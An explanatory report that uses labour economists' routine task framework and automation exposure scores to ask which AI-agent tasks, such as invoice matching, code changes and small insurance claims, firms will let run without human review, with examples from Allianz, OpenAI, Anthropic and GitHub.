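# Which AI agent tasks will run without human review: the routine task framework as a forecast

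## What it means for an agent to work without human review

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending a message or changing a record. Firms have begun to give agents ordinary office work, and someone has to decide for each task whether a person will check what the agent does. Labour economists have long predicted which tasks machines will take over by asking whether a task is routine, meaning that a worker could do it by following explicit rules. A newer question is whether the same test predicts which tasks firms will let agents do without human review.

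An imaginary insurer gives an agent three tasks. In accounts, the agent matches invoices by comparing each supplier's bill with the purchase order and the record of what arrived, and it approves the bill for payment if all three agree. In IT, it changes software, for instance by fixing a fault in the app customers use to file claims. In the claims department, it decides small claims.

A task is a unit of work with an identifiable output, such as one matched invoice or one decided claim. A job is a bundle of tasks, so an accounts clerk may lose the invoice matching but still telephone suppliers whose bills are wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a slightly wider definition that counts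 the whole software system around the model as the agent. The wider definition is useful here because the surrounding software usually holds the settings that make an agent stop and ask a person.

Developers train some agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries a task many times and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI trained the model behind its coding agent Codex this way on real coding tasks, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Your Robot Dev Team*.

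### Handing over the task and dropping the review

The insurer must decide, for each task, whether the agent does the work and whether a person reviews it. Human review means a person checks an agent's action or output, either before it takes effect or soon enough afterwards to correct it. An action or output is unreviewed if it takes effect and no person checks that particular one in time.

The insurer Allianz has a person approve each payment for one kind of small claim but not for another. In German pet health insurance, its software reads the invoice and pays automatically within hours, and staff make regular sample checks, according to Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers* (2026). In Australia, the company uses agents for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025),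 a planner agent starts the work, other agents check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and the amount due, and an audit agent writes a summary. An Allianz executive said that "payout decisions are never automated," and a member of staff makes the payment decision less than five minutes after the customer filed the claim.

Allianz describes the German system as text recognition plus AI models and does not call it an agent, but this makes little difference to the comparison, because in both countries software does nearly all the work on small, frequent claims. Someone who had predicted that insurers would automate such claims would have been right in both countries, but would still not have known whether a person looks at a claim before the insurer pays it.

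Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy, meaning the extent to which it works without its user, as a choice its designer makes separately from how capable the agent is. They describe five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and request, which is for a study of the economic effects of generative AI. The user's role shrinks across the versions, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The operator plans the research and calls on the agent for help, while the observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The cases are invented, and firms surely consider capability when they decide how much autonomy to give an agent. Still, the argument explains why a high score on a test of ability is not enough to tell how much checking a firm will do.

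### Five forms of review

Writers on agents classify human review differently. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build these systems, lists approval before execution, review after it, and triggers that send unusual cases to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes live monitoring, batch review, and AI-assisted oversight. Five categories are enough if the only question is whether anyone has looked at a given output: approval of every step, approval of the finished output, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, sampled audit afterwards, and no review.

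By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve every action. If the insurer's engineers keep that default, one of them must click yes before the agent runs each command. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, has a comparable setting with three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", which Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) read from the code in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. Under "always", the agent asks for human input after every step, but a developer can add an automatic reply that may let the agent continue after a delay if nobody answers. Even under the strictest value, then, the agent may take steps that no person has seen. Approving every step is also tiring, and Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant requests for approval produce habit and superficial consent. According to the Singapore document,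 approving each action becomes impossible once the chains of action grow long.

A firm can instead let the agent finish and have a person approve the result, as Allianz does with claims for spoiled food. Software teams do this through the pull request, a proposed set of changes that waits for someone to merge it into the main code. If a repository on the code-hosting service GitHub requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked GitHub's agent, Copilot, for a change does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

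The timing of such a check matters. Shi and DiFranzo point out that review at the pull request works when merging is the consequential act, but comes too late if the agent's tests have already called outside services or a command has exposed a secret. GitHub's defaults cover part of this gap. Certain automated scripts, which may have access to secrets, do not run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks to allow them, though a repository's owners can turn this requirement off. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, calls it "notification" when an agent asks only after doing something irreversible, since the person then has no control over the action.

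Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary takes less effort than approving each step. A Claude Code user can turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step, and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve more often than new ones and also interrupt more often, and it concludes that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. That seems right, but being able to intervene is a weaker check than looking at what the agent did. An action taken while the engineer is at lunch is unreviewed at that moment, even if the engineer could have stopped it. Turning on auto-approve doesn't necessarily mean the work goes unreviewed, because the engineer may still read the finished change line by line afterwards.

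Allianz's staff do a sampled audit of German pet claims, a practice much older than AI agents. In 2003 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) described a rule that let federal agencies examine a statistical sample of payment vouchers of up to $2,500, instead of following the traditional practice of examining every voucher before payment. Each agency had to weigh costs against benefits to set its own limit within that maximum. Suppose the imaginary insurer has a clerk check one matched invoice in twenty. The clerk will learn roughly how often the agent errs, and may get the process fixed. But the other nineteen invoices are still unreviewed, and an error in one of them stands unless it is discovered some other way.

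In this report, a change counts as unreviewed if only other agents or automated tests have checked it, even if those checks are excellent. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that works this way much of the time. The team started with three engineers and built an internal product in five months, merging roughly 1,500 pull requests, with Codex writing every line. People on the team can review pull requests but don't have to. Agents do almost all the reviewing and often merge their own changes. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but he adds that the same practice would be irresponsible in a team with low output.

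Lopopolo also writes that humans "always remain in the loop", meaning that they set priorities and validate outcomes. Allianz uses the same phrase both for a claims handler who decides each payment and for a company-wide principle that includes sample checks. Because the phrase covers all of these arrangements, it is of no use in a forecast.

Firms often mix forms of review within one task by sorting the outputs. The accounting software company Sage Intacct offers AI invoice matching in which a firm sets a tolerance, so that small discrepancies don't need review and people can concentrate on the real exceptions. At the insurer Lemonade, AI pays instantly approved claims within seconds, too fast for a person to check them first, and staff handle every other claim. In the Australian food claims, potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, according to Allianz's *For People. For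 Pets. For Trust* (2026). "Deciding claims" is therefore sometimes too coarse a description, because paying a claim and refusing one can fall under different forms of review in the same department.

### Where the checking goes

Shi and DiFranzo argue that when a firm stops checking each step or each output, the work of checking moves to other places, of which they distinguish four.

Before the agent runs, someone has to decide what it may touch. At the insurer this means choosing the tolerance for invoices, the parts of the code that the agent can change, and the largest claim it can pay. While it runs, the software has to keep enough of a record for someone to notice trouble and stop it. Afterwards someone has to confirm that the result is right and repair it if not. Repair is easy for a change to a file and harder for a payment that has left the bank. Some checking happens only in a dispute,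 when a customer complains about a refusal and a person looks at the claim for the first time. Allianz promises that a human takes over whenever a customer complains.

Removing human review changes who has to find an agent's mistakes. A claims handler who reviews refusals is paid to find them. If the insurer drops that review, the customer has to find them without pay and with less information.

There is also no guarantee that anyone will examine the work later. Customers have a reason to complain when the agent underpays them but not when it overpays them, so a dispute process will find underpayments and miss most overpayments. An insurer that relied on complaints alone could wrongly believe for a long time that its agent was accurate.

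### What a forecast has to name

A forecast of unreviewed work has to name the task, the form of review, a date, the kind of firm, and the share of those firms, since there will always be exceptions. Without these details, a forecast such as "Agents will soon handle invoices on their own" fits almost any outcome and cannot turn out false. A usable forecast might be that by the end of 2028, most large European insurers that use agents to match invoices will pay matched invoices under 1,000 euros with no human check beyond a sampled audit. The kind of firm matters because practice differs so much. A hospital's payroll office probably can't leave errors to be fixed later, as a software team can when its product is still in internal testing.

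This forecast is wrong if most of those insurers still have a clerk approve each invoice at the end of 2028. That holds even if the agents match invoices perfectly, because the forecast was that clerks would stop approving them. A forecast that review will continue can also be wrong, for example if it predicted that people would keep checking refusals of claims and insurers began to send refusals that nobody had read. Insurers that never gave the task to an agent don't count here, since they are relevant to a separate forecast about automation.

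Scoring is harder than this suggests, because a firm may require review that nobody actually does. A clerk who approves four hundred invoices an hour is clicking without checking them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for documenting how far firms can rely on their agents, lists evidence that would show whether reviewers are checking: how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject what the agent proposes, and whether they notice wrong proposals that a tester has planted and blocked from taking effect. The planted errors are the most informative, because a low rejection rate might mean that nobody is reading or only that the agent is seldom wrong, and planted errors help distinguish the two. If reviewers approve most of them, it is fair to call the work unreviewed in practice, whatever the firm's policy required.

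Anthropic notes that an agent that appears to run alone in its data may have its work reviewed by a person later, inside the customer's own systems, where Anthropic cannot see it. Cihon and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which one agent talks to a person while numerous sub-agents work without direct human input, so most of the actions are unreviewed even though a human is nominally present. Public documents give little help in telling these cases apart. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and similar sources on agents. They found clear descriptions of the agent's tools in 40, of the point at which someone could stop it in 6, and of a way for an affected person to challenge its actions in 1. They chose sources rich in technical detail and relied on one main coder. They also measured only what the documents disclose, so firms may well have controls that they do not publish.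 An outsider who wants to score a forecast will usually need evidence from inside the firm.

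## The routine task framework and the forecast it gives

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, tested the routine task theory on nearly forty years of data. They wanted to explain why firms that adopted computers also employed more graduates. They argued that a computer does some of the tasks in a job and that graduates tend to be better at the rest. The theory is about who does a task, so using it to forecast who checks the task requires an extra assumption.

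### What makes a task routine

In their definition, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. A programmer must be able to state in advance what the machine should do in every situation. Their first example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. One surviving silk portrait took more than 10,000 cards, so routine work can be intricate. They counted driving through city traffic as non-routine, even though most adults find it easy, because nobody knew how to write down the rules.

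They combined this distinction with a second one, between cognitive tasks, which deal with information, and manual tasks. They made a separate prediction about computers for each cell of the resulting grid.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Keeping records, calculating, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers replace many workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, testing hypotheses, selling, managing people. Computers make workers more productive. |
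| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace many workers. | Truck driving, cleaning buildings. Computers make little difference. |

The imaginary insurer's invoice matching is routine work, like record-keeping. Fixing a fault in its app is non-routine cognitive work, because someone first has to find out what is wrong. Handling small claims includes both routine and non-routine work. Comparing a claim with the policy limit can be done by following a rule, but an experienced handler who notices that a customer's story is odd probably couldn't write down how they noticed.

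If the grid also predicted review, the insurer would let the agent match invoices without review and would keep people checking its code and its harder claims. Two firms from the previous section do the opposite. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI merges code that no person has read. Allianz's staff in Australia approve every payment for spoiled food. Two cases can't refute a forecast about most firms, but they are a reason to examine how the theory works before using its categories.

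### What happens when computers get cheaper

In the authors' model, an economy makes its output Q from routine and non-routine work:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

Here L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour, and C is computer capital, the machines and software that do routine tasks. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of non-routine work. The model adds L_R and C, so a unit of computer capital does the same work as a unit of routine labour. The model multiplies routine by non-routine work, so more of one makes the other more valuable.

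The model takes as given that the price of computer capital, ρ, keeps falling. No firm will pay a clerk more for a unit of work than a computer would cost, so the routine wage falls in step with ρ. Because routine work has become cheap, firms buy much more computing. This makes non-routine workers more productive, and their wage rises. A lawyer, for example, can search far more cases before writing a brief. Some workers who could do either kind of work therefore move from routine to non-routine work.

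These effects can be strong. Suppose β is one half and ρ falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Before the fall, both wages are 0.50, and the economy uses one unit of routine work for each unit of non-routine work. Afterwards, the routine wage is 0.25, the non-routine wage is 1.00, and the economy uses four units of routine work for each non-routine unit. A worker who can do four units of routine work in the time it takes to do one non-routine unit used to earn four times as much from routine work. Now both kinds of work pay this worker the same, and routine workers who are even slightly better at non-routine work will switch. The economy therefore does more routine work with fewer people, because computers do all the extra work as well as the work of those who left.

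The model then gives each industry its own β. Industries that depend heavily on routine work gain most from cheap computing, which leads to two testable predictions. These industries should buy the most computing, and they should move the most labour from routine to non-routine tasks.

### The evidence from 1960 to 1998

The paper takes its measures of tasks from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government handbook whose examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. It uses five of those scales. Routine cognitive work is measured by how far a job requires people to meet set limits, tolerances or standards, and routine manual work by finger dexterity. The other three scales are mathematics, responsibility for directing and planning, and coordination of eye, hand and foot. The paper combines the ratings with census and survey data on employment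 from 1960 to 1998, and expresses each rating as a percentile of its 1960 distribution.

Industries that did more routine work in 1960 adopted more computers. If one industry's routine share was 10 percentage points higher than another's, the model predicted it would rank 19 percentage points higher by computer use in 1997. The relationship is statistically strong, but routine share accounted for only a tenth of the variation among the 140 industries, so a forecast based on it alone would have been right on average but often wrong about a particular industry.

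The work people did also changed as the theory predicts. Between 1970 and 1998, routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 percentile points and routine manual work by 4.3. Non-routine analytic work rose by 6.8 points, and non-routine interactive work, such as managing people, rose by 11.5. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest. During the 1960s, both kinds of routine work had grown, and there was no significant link between an industry's change in tasks and its later computerisation. This makes it less likely that the link found in later decades merely reflects an older trend.

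Tasks also changed inside occupations that kept the same name. The government's 1976 careers handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. The 2000 edition described many of them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Across 470 occupations, routine cognitive work fell most between the 1977 and 1991 editions of the dictionary in those where computer use grew fastest. Routine manual work showed no such relationship.

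Autor and colleagues' best-known estimate, that the model can explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for graduates from 1970 to 1998, is one of their less secure results. Their 2001 draft put the figure at 30 to 40%. In the published text, the shifts between occupations that they attribute to computers explain only 20 to 25% of this growth over the whole period. The figure reaches 60 to 90% when they restrict the calculation to the years after 1980 and add changes within occupations. They call the exercise illustrative because changes in tasks may lead firms to buy computers, as well as the reverse. The link between computers and routine cognitive work also depends on the ratings used, and with a broader measure it was significant only in the 1990s.

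The evidence supports the claim that, on average, work that fits explicit rules moved from people to computers over decades. None of the data record whether anyone checked the computers' output.

### Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, no amount of theory about cars can replace a driver's skill. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) calls the limit this places on automation Polanyi's paradox. Programmers cannot write rules for a process nobody explicitly understands. People break eggs into bowls, recognise birds from a glimpse and write persuasive paragraphs without knowing the rules they follow.

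Autor describes two ways round the limit. One is machine learning, in which a system infers the rules from examples; a later section covers what this changes. The other is environmental control, which means simplifying the surroundings until explicit rules are enough. Robots fit windscreens on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but technicians replace broken windscreens. Robots from Kiva Systems, which Amazon bought in 2012, carry whole shelves across a level warehouse floor, but people still pick out the goods.

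Environmental control, in which a firm changes a task to suit the machine, makes it harder to say once and for all which tasks are routine. Matching suppliers' bills takes some interpretation when suppliers can write to the insurer in whatever form they like, but it becomes routine if the insurer accepts only electronic invoices with an order number in a fixed field.

Polanyi's paradox also suggests why people might go on reviewing non-routine work. A reviewer only has to recognise a good result, not explain how to produce one. An editor may see at once that a paragraph isn't persuasive without being able to state the rules of persuasive writing. The firm can have a person check such work, but it can't easily write software to check it.

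### When the machine is cheaper

A machine may be able to do a task and still cost more than a clerk. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built this into a model they published in 2018. They arrange tasks in a line according to how large an advantage workers have over machines. Up to a certain point on the line, technology allows a machine to do the task, and beyond it only people can. Even before that point, a firm uses the machine only if it is cheaper. If m is the cost of doing a task once by machine, w the hourly wage and γ the number of times a worker can do it in an hour, the condition is

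m < w / γ

Suppose a clerk costs the insurer 30 euros an hour and matches 60 invoices an hour, or 50 cents an invoice. If an agent costs 10 cents an invoice, the insurer uses the agent. If better software let the clerk match 400 invoices an hour, at 7.5 cents each, the clerk would keep the task even though the agent could do it. Acemoglu and Restrepo also let new tasks appear at the far end of the line, where workers have the greatest advantage, so automation doesn't necessarily reduce total demand for labour.

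This is a better basis for a forecast about agents than asking only whether a task is routine. It explains why firms may leave a task with people for years after a machine could do it, and why the date of automation depends on wages as well as technology.

### Neither model has a reviewer in it

In both models, machines always complete their tasks correctly, so nobody has a reason to check the work. Autor and colleagues add units of computer capital to units of routine labour as if they were interchangeable. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a firm pays m and gets a completed task.

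In the invoice example, if a clerk spends 20 seconds checking each of the agent's matches, the check costs about 17 cents and the total is 27 cents. That is less than the 50 cents it costs to have the clerk do the matching, so the insurer can automate and keep the review. If checking takes as long as matching, the total is 60 cents, and the insurer must either leave the work with the clerk or let the agent do it unreviewed. The condition m < w/γ holds in both cases, so a forecaster cannot use it to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

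If review is non-routine work, the 2003 model predicts that it will get more expensive as computers get cheaper, and will make up a growing share of the cost of an automated task. A later section covers when dropping the review is profitable for a firm.

It is less clear whether review is itself routine. One of the dictionary's examples of routine cognitive work is preparing and verifying voter lists from official registration records. But the authors include responding to discrepancies among the problem-solving tasks for which computers raise demand. It seems that comparing two records is routine, but deciding what to do when they differ is not. For the insurer, this would mean that software compares the documents, a person handles the mismatches, and everything that matches goes through without human review.

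This is the most sensible form of the forecast that routine tasks will run unreviewed. It still assumes that if a rule can do a task, a rule can also check it, and that such work fails in predictable ways. Neither model contains these assumptions.

### Can a rule check what a rule can do?

There is a good argument for the premise. If the rules for a task are complete, the firm can run them twice and compare the results, and any difference is an error. Ordinary programs also tend to fail visibly. A program that meets a situation its programmer did not foresee will typically reach a dead end (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002, *Upstairs, Downstairs*). The unsolved case then goes to a person, who doesn't have to check all the others to find it.

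However, running a rule twice only shows that the machine followed it. Suppose that 90 boxes reach the insurer but an employee records 100. The order, the bill and the delivery record all agree, so the agent approves the payment. Every rerun will give the same result, because the error is in the delivery record.

*Upstairs, Downstairs* provides a partial test of the premise because it describes in detail how one large American bank, which it calls by the pseudonym Cabot Bank, checked its automated work. Over 15 months from April 1998, the researchers interviewed staff 25 times and watched them work for about 20 hours. The bank handled 2.8 million cheques a day. In 1994 it began photographing them and using software to read the amounts. By 1999 the software succeeded with about 57% of cheques, and employees typed in the rest. A computer then added up the cheques in each multi-cheque deposit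 and compared the total with the customer's deposit slip. If the two totals differed, an employee called an image balancer looked for the mistake.

This partly supports the premise. A simple rule did most of the checking, and image balancers dealt with what it flagged. The department's staff fell from 67 to 53 people per million cheques, and image balancers were the largest group, at 22 of the 53.

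The case also shows that work need not be routine to be checked by rule. The same authors' 2003 paper gives reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as an example of a non-routine task. Cabot Bank could still catch a misreading, whether by a person or a machine, because the cheques had to add up to the total on the slip. No one needed to know the rules for reading handwriting, because the bank had an independent figure to check against. By the same reasoning, the insurer may be able to test a software fix automatically even though writing it was non-routine, but may be unable to do so for a delivery record that someone filled in by following a simple procedure.

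The software sometimes rejected an amount it had read correctly, which took an employee a few moments to resolve. At other times it accepted a wrong amount without any visible sign of failure. These errors cost the bank much more, because an employee or a customer had to discover them and the bank then had to undo them. The bank adjusted the software to keep the total cost of processing as low as possible, rather than to eliminate such misreadings at any price.

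Cost also determined how the bank checked signatures. Before it reorganised the work, clerks compared signatures with the cards on file only for cheques above $2,000. The grid classes verifying signatures as non-routine, so it would have predicted that people kept doing it, but for smaller cheques the bank skipped this check. The 2003 paper mentions another case: cash machines took over much of a teller's work although they could not verify signatures. A firm that automates a task does not have to reproduce every check that people used to make.

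Some errors arose between tasks, so checking each step separately would not have found them. A customer short of cash might write several cheques and then stop them. One clerk handled the stop order and another the overdraft, and because each saw only part of the problem, the customer could wrongly pay a fee for each. Several agents that each do one routine step well could make the same kind of mistake.

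The second half of the premise, that routine tasks fail predictably, is the weaker half for AI agents. A traditional program stops when it has no instruction for a case, but a language model can produce a plausible answer to almost any input, so an agent may approve an unfamiliar kind of invoice instead of stopping. Failures were predictable more because of the old software than because the tasks were routine. The insurer can regain some of that predictability by having the agent write an ordinary matching program that approves the invoices. If the agent reads and judges each invoice itself, the routine nature of the task is much less reassuring.

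Cabot Bank is one firm using 1990s software, so its case cannot show how often today's agents err on routine work, but it does show that the premise is not generally true. The work the bank left unchecked is better explained by the existence of an independent record to compare with and the small sum at stake than by whether the task was routine.

### A definition that moves with the technology

An obvious objection to the framework is that it is circular. If a task is routine when a machine can do it by following rules, then "computers replace people in routine tasks" is almost true by definition. The problem gets worse as machines improve. Driving was considered non-routine in 2003, but *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars now give more than 450,000 paid rides a week. If economists respond by reclassifying driving as routine,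 the theory can never be wrong, which makes it useless for forecasting.

Defenders can reply that the definition was always relative to a technology. Autor stresses that "routine" here means that people can fully codify the task, not that it is dull. The 2003 paper said that non-routine cognitive tasks did not yet lend themselves to computerisation, and that neural networks were under development but had played little part in the computer revolution. On this reading, the spread of driverless cars reflects a new technology and is no evidence that the theory misdescribed the old one.

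The 2003 tests also avoid circular reasoning. The dictionary was meant to help employment offices place job seekers, so its examiners had not rated occupations by what computers could do. The tests could have contradicted the framework by showing that industries with a high routine share bought no more computers than others. One prediction did fail, since routine manual work did not decline faster in the occupations that computerised most.

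The reply successfully defends the historical research, but it leaves open which categories to use for AI agents. A forecaster can keep the 2003 categories, whose track record is for software that follows written rules, or redraw them to fit what agents can do. The redrawn categories may be better, but the old track record wouldn't apply to them. Either way, the forecaster has to settle on a list of routine tasks before seeing which tasks firms hand over to agents.

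### Recent attempts to extend the grid

Some researchers have replaced the routine category. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. One explanation is that movement and perception have had far longer to evolve than mathematical ability. Skills that evolved late should vary more from person to person, so Schaal treats wide variation in human performance as a sign that a task suits AI. The index's other three factors are how much the task depends on tacit knowledge, how much digital data is available to learn from, and how far the brain's specialised methods surpass those of neural networks.

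Schaal had AI models score about 19,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government database that succeeded the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. The 2003 grid put managing people among the tasks where computers help workers rather than replace them, so the two schemes classify some of the best-paid work in the economy differently. None of Schaal's four factors covers whether anyone could tell a good result from a bad one.

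Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga keep the original grid but divide it more finely. They rate each task from 0 to 4 on its cognitive complexity, the physical difficulty of using AI for it, and how far law and professional rules restrict that use. Three language models classified 23,850 combinations of tasks and activities in 923 occupations. By this count, 40.2% of American working time, weighted by its economic importance, goes to purely digital tasks that are within AI's cognitive reach and face no professional or legal barrier. Professional standards, regulation or the need for a morally responsible person block another 19.6%.

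Their cognitive scale bears more directly on review than the 2003 grid does. At level 1, someone could write a complete manual for the task. At level 2, a manual can only offer guidance, and two competent workers may produce different results that are equally good. They introduce this distinction for another purpose, but it affects how a firm can check the work. If all competent workers would produce the same output, a firm can have the task done twice and treat any difference as a sign of error. At level 2, a difference doesn't show that either output is wrong, so someone has to judge the output on its merits.

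Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's scale measures what it would take for AI to cut the time a worker spends on a task by at least half, not what it would take to end human review. A claims handler who used to spend ten minutes on a claim would meet that standard by spending four minutes checking the agent's decision, or by no longer looking at the claim at all. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga plan to cover the consequences of failure, and how these interact with verification, in a later paper.

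## How well task scores have predicted automation so far

An exposure score is an estimate of how much of a task or occupation a given technology could do. Economists have published many such scores, and the older ones can now be compared with what happened. Most of these comparisons use employment, which is only an indirect sign of what machines do, because official statistics count workers rather than tasks.

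### The 47% estimate

The best-known score comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which put 47% of American employment at high risk of computerisation, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

Frey and Osborne thought the routine task framework had described the past well but would not hold in the twenty-first century, because machine learning let computers do many non-routine tasks too. They kept the production function of the 2003 model but changed how it divided labour into two kinds, so that a task resists automation only if it involves one of three engineering bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, such as handling irregular objects in a cluttered room; creative intelligence; and social intelligence, such as negotiating or caring for people.

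To turn this into numbers, they and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing those they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and otherwise a 0. They then took nine O*NET ratings that correspond to the bottlenecks, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and trained a statistical classifier to reproduce the labels from the ratings. The classifier estimates a number f for each occupation and converts it into a probability:

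P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The probability is one half when f is zero and approaches 1 as f increases. Frey and Osborne applied the classifier to 702 occupations and called those with a probability above 0.7 high-risk. These occupations employed 47% of workers.

Frey and Osborne trained their classifier on half of the 70 hand-labelled occupations and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right, because the same people had labelled the test occupations.

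Critics objected that the method scored whole occupations. One of the insurer's claims handlers may spend the day comparing forms with policies while another calms angry customers, yet both get the same probability. Hyee, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports a later estimate that allowed for differences between jobs in the same occupation. It put 14% of jobs at high risk on average across countries, and 10% in the United States. Frey and Osborne had themselves warned that they did not capture variation within occupations and had not tried to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear.

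### What happened to the jobs at risk

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compared the 14% estimate with employment from 2012 to 2019. Total employment grew in all 21 countries, and no more slowly in those with more jobs at risk. The score was better at predicting which occupations would grow faster. Employment grew by 6% on average in the riskier half of 38 occupations and by 18% in the safer half. There were large exceptions, such as food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk, at 50%, and the second-fastest growth.

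Broady's 2026 slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago use Frey and Osborne's risk groups to compare changes in employment. Between 2019 and 2024, employment fell by an average of 2.6% in high-risk occupations and 6.3% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by an average of 1.9% in low-risk ones. The scores were right about the safest group but put the other two in the wrong order, though the pandemic probably affected the result. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel, 2022) found little evidence of dramatic trends in US government data and projections for the occupations considered most vulnerable.

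Task scores have a modest record, but employment is a poor test of how well they predict automation. If software handles half of each clerk's invoices and the insurer's business doubles, the insurer still needs as many clerks. The OECD thinks something similar may explain its results by country, since automation can lower prices and so raise demand. An occupation can therefore grow while machines take over much of its work. It can also shrink for reasons unrelated to automation.

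The 2013 scores also depended on a view of what would be hard for computers. Frey and Osborne put most scientists in the low-risk group because their work takes creativity, and gave mathematicians as an example. Ten years later, mathematicians ranked at the top of the next influential score.

### A score for language models

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, scored tasks and then added up the results for each occupation, which avoids some of the trouble with whole occupations. Human raters and OpenAI's model GPT-4 gave O*NET tasks and activities one of three labels:

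- **E0:** a language model would not save much time, or would lower the quality of the result.
- **E1:** a chatbot alone could at least halve the time a person needs, at the same quality.
- **E2:** a chatbot alone could not do this, but software built on a language model could.

The paper combines the labels in three ways. Alpha is the share of an occupation's tasks labelled E1. Beta is alpha plus half of the E2 share, because the extra software takes further investment. Zeta is alpha plus the whole E2 share. Suppose a claims handler has ten tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Alpha is then 20%, beta 40% and zeta 60%.

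By the beta measure, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. The labels are rough, since GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on only about two thirds of tasks, although they agreed much better on whole occupations. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology. Their measure also does not distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one, which partly explains the reversal on mathematicians, whom the human raters gave a zeta of 100%. A tool could halve the time each of a mathematician's tasks takes without being able to do the whole job, which was Frey and Osborne's standard.

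The paper also compares its scores with older ones, including measures of routine work. With the other scores and wages held constant, an occupation one standard deviation higher in routine cognitive work had a human-rated exposure 3.6 percentage points higher. For routine manual work, exposure was 11 points lower. The old routine category therefore still predicted the right direction for cognitive work but not for manual work, since a language model can't do physical tasks such as sorting parcels. Frey and Osborne's probabilities had a slightly negative relationship with the new scores.

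Schaal's index, which starts from Moravec's paradox, shows the same break between older and newer indices. It correlates at 0.72 with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues but has no positive relationship with indices from before language models. The agreement between the two newer indices is limited evidence that they are accurate, because language models rated tasks from the same government database for both, and the ratings may share the same mistakes.

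### From possible use to actual use

Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) measured "observed exposure", which covers tasks that people already do with Claude. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude's records contain enough work-related use of it. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which the person and Claude work together gets half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. If claims handlers spent 40% of their time on tasks they fully delegate to Claude, 20% on tasks they do together with it, and the rest on telephone calls, the occupation would score 40% plus half of 20%, or 50%.

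The theoretical scores were good at predicting which tasks people would not use Claude for. Only 3% of Claude's use was for tasks with a beta of zero, although roughly half of all tasks have that label. Some of this success was inevitable, because a chatbot cannot do physical work such as mopping a floor. The scores were much worse at predicting which of the feasible tasks people would give to Claude. In computer and mathematical occupations, beta was 94% but observed exposure was only 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude authorise drug refills and pass prescription information to pharmacies, a task rated as fully exposed. They suggest that use lags because of model limitations, legal constraints, and the need for special software and human verification.

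Observed exposure also correlated with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034, but beta alone did not. For each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. However, these projections are themselves forecasts. Actual unemployment had not clearly risen in the most exposed occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start jobs in those occupations than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant.

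Observed scores also depend on who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, point out that computer and mathematical occupations produced 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but have only 3.4% of American employment, so they are over-represented by a factor of about nine. Food preparation workers are under-represented by a factor of more than twelve. A high observed score can therefore mean that AI suits the work, or that people in that occupation happen to like Claude.

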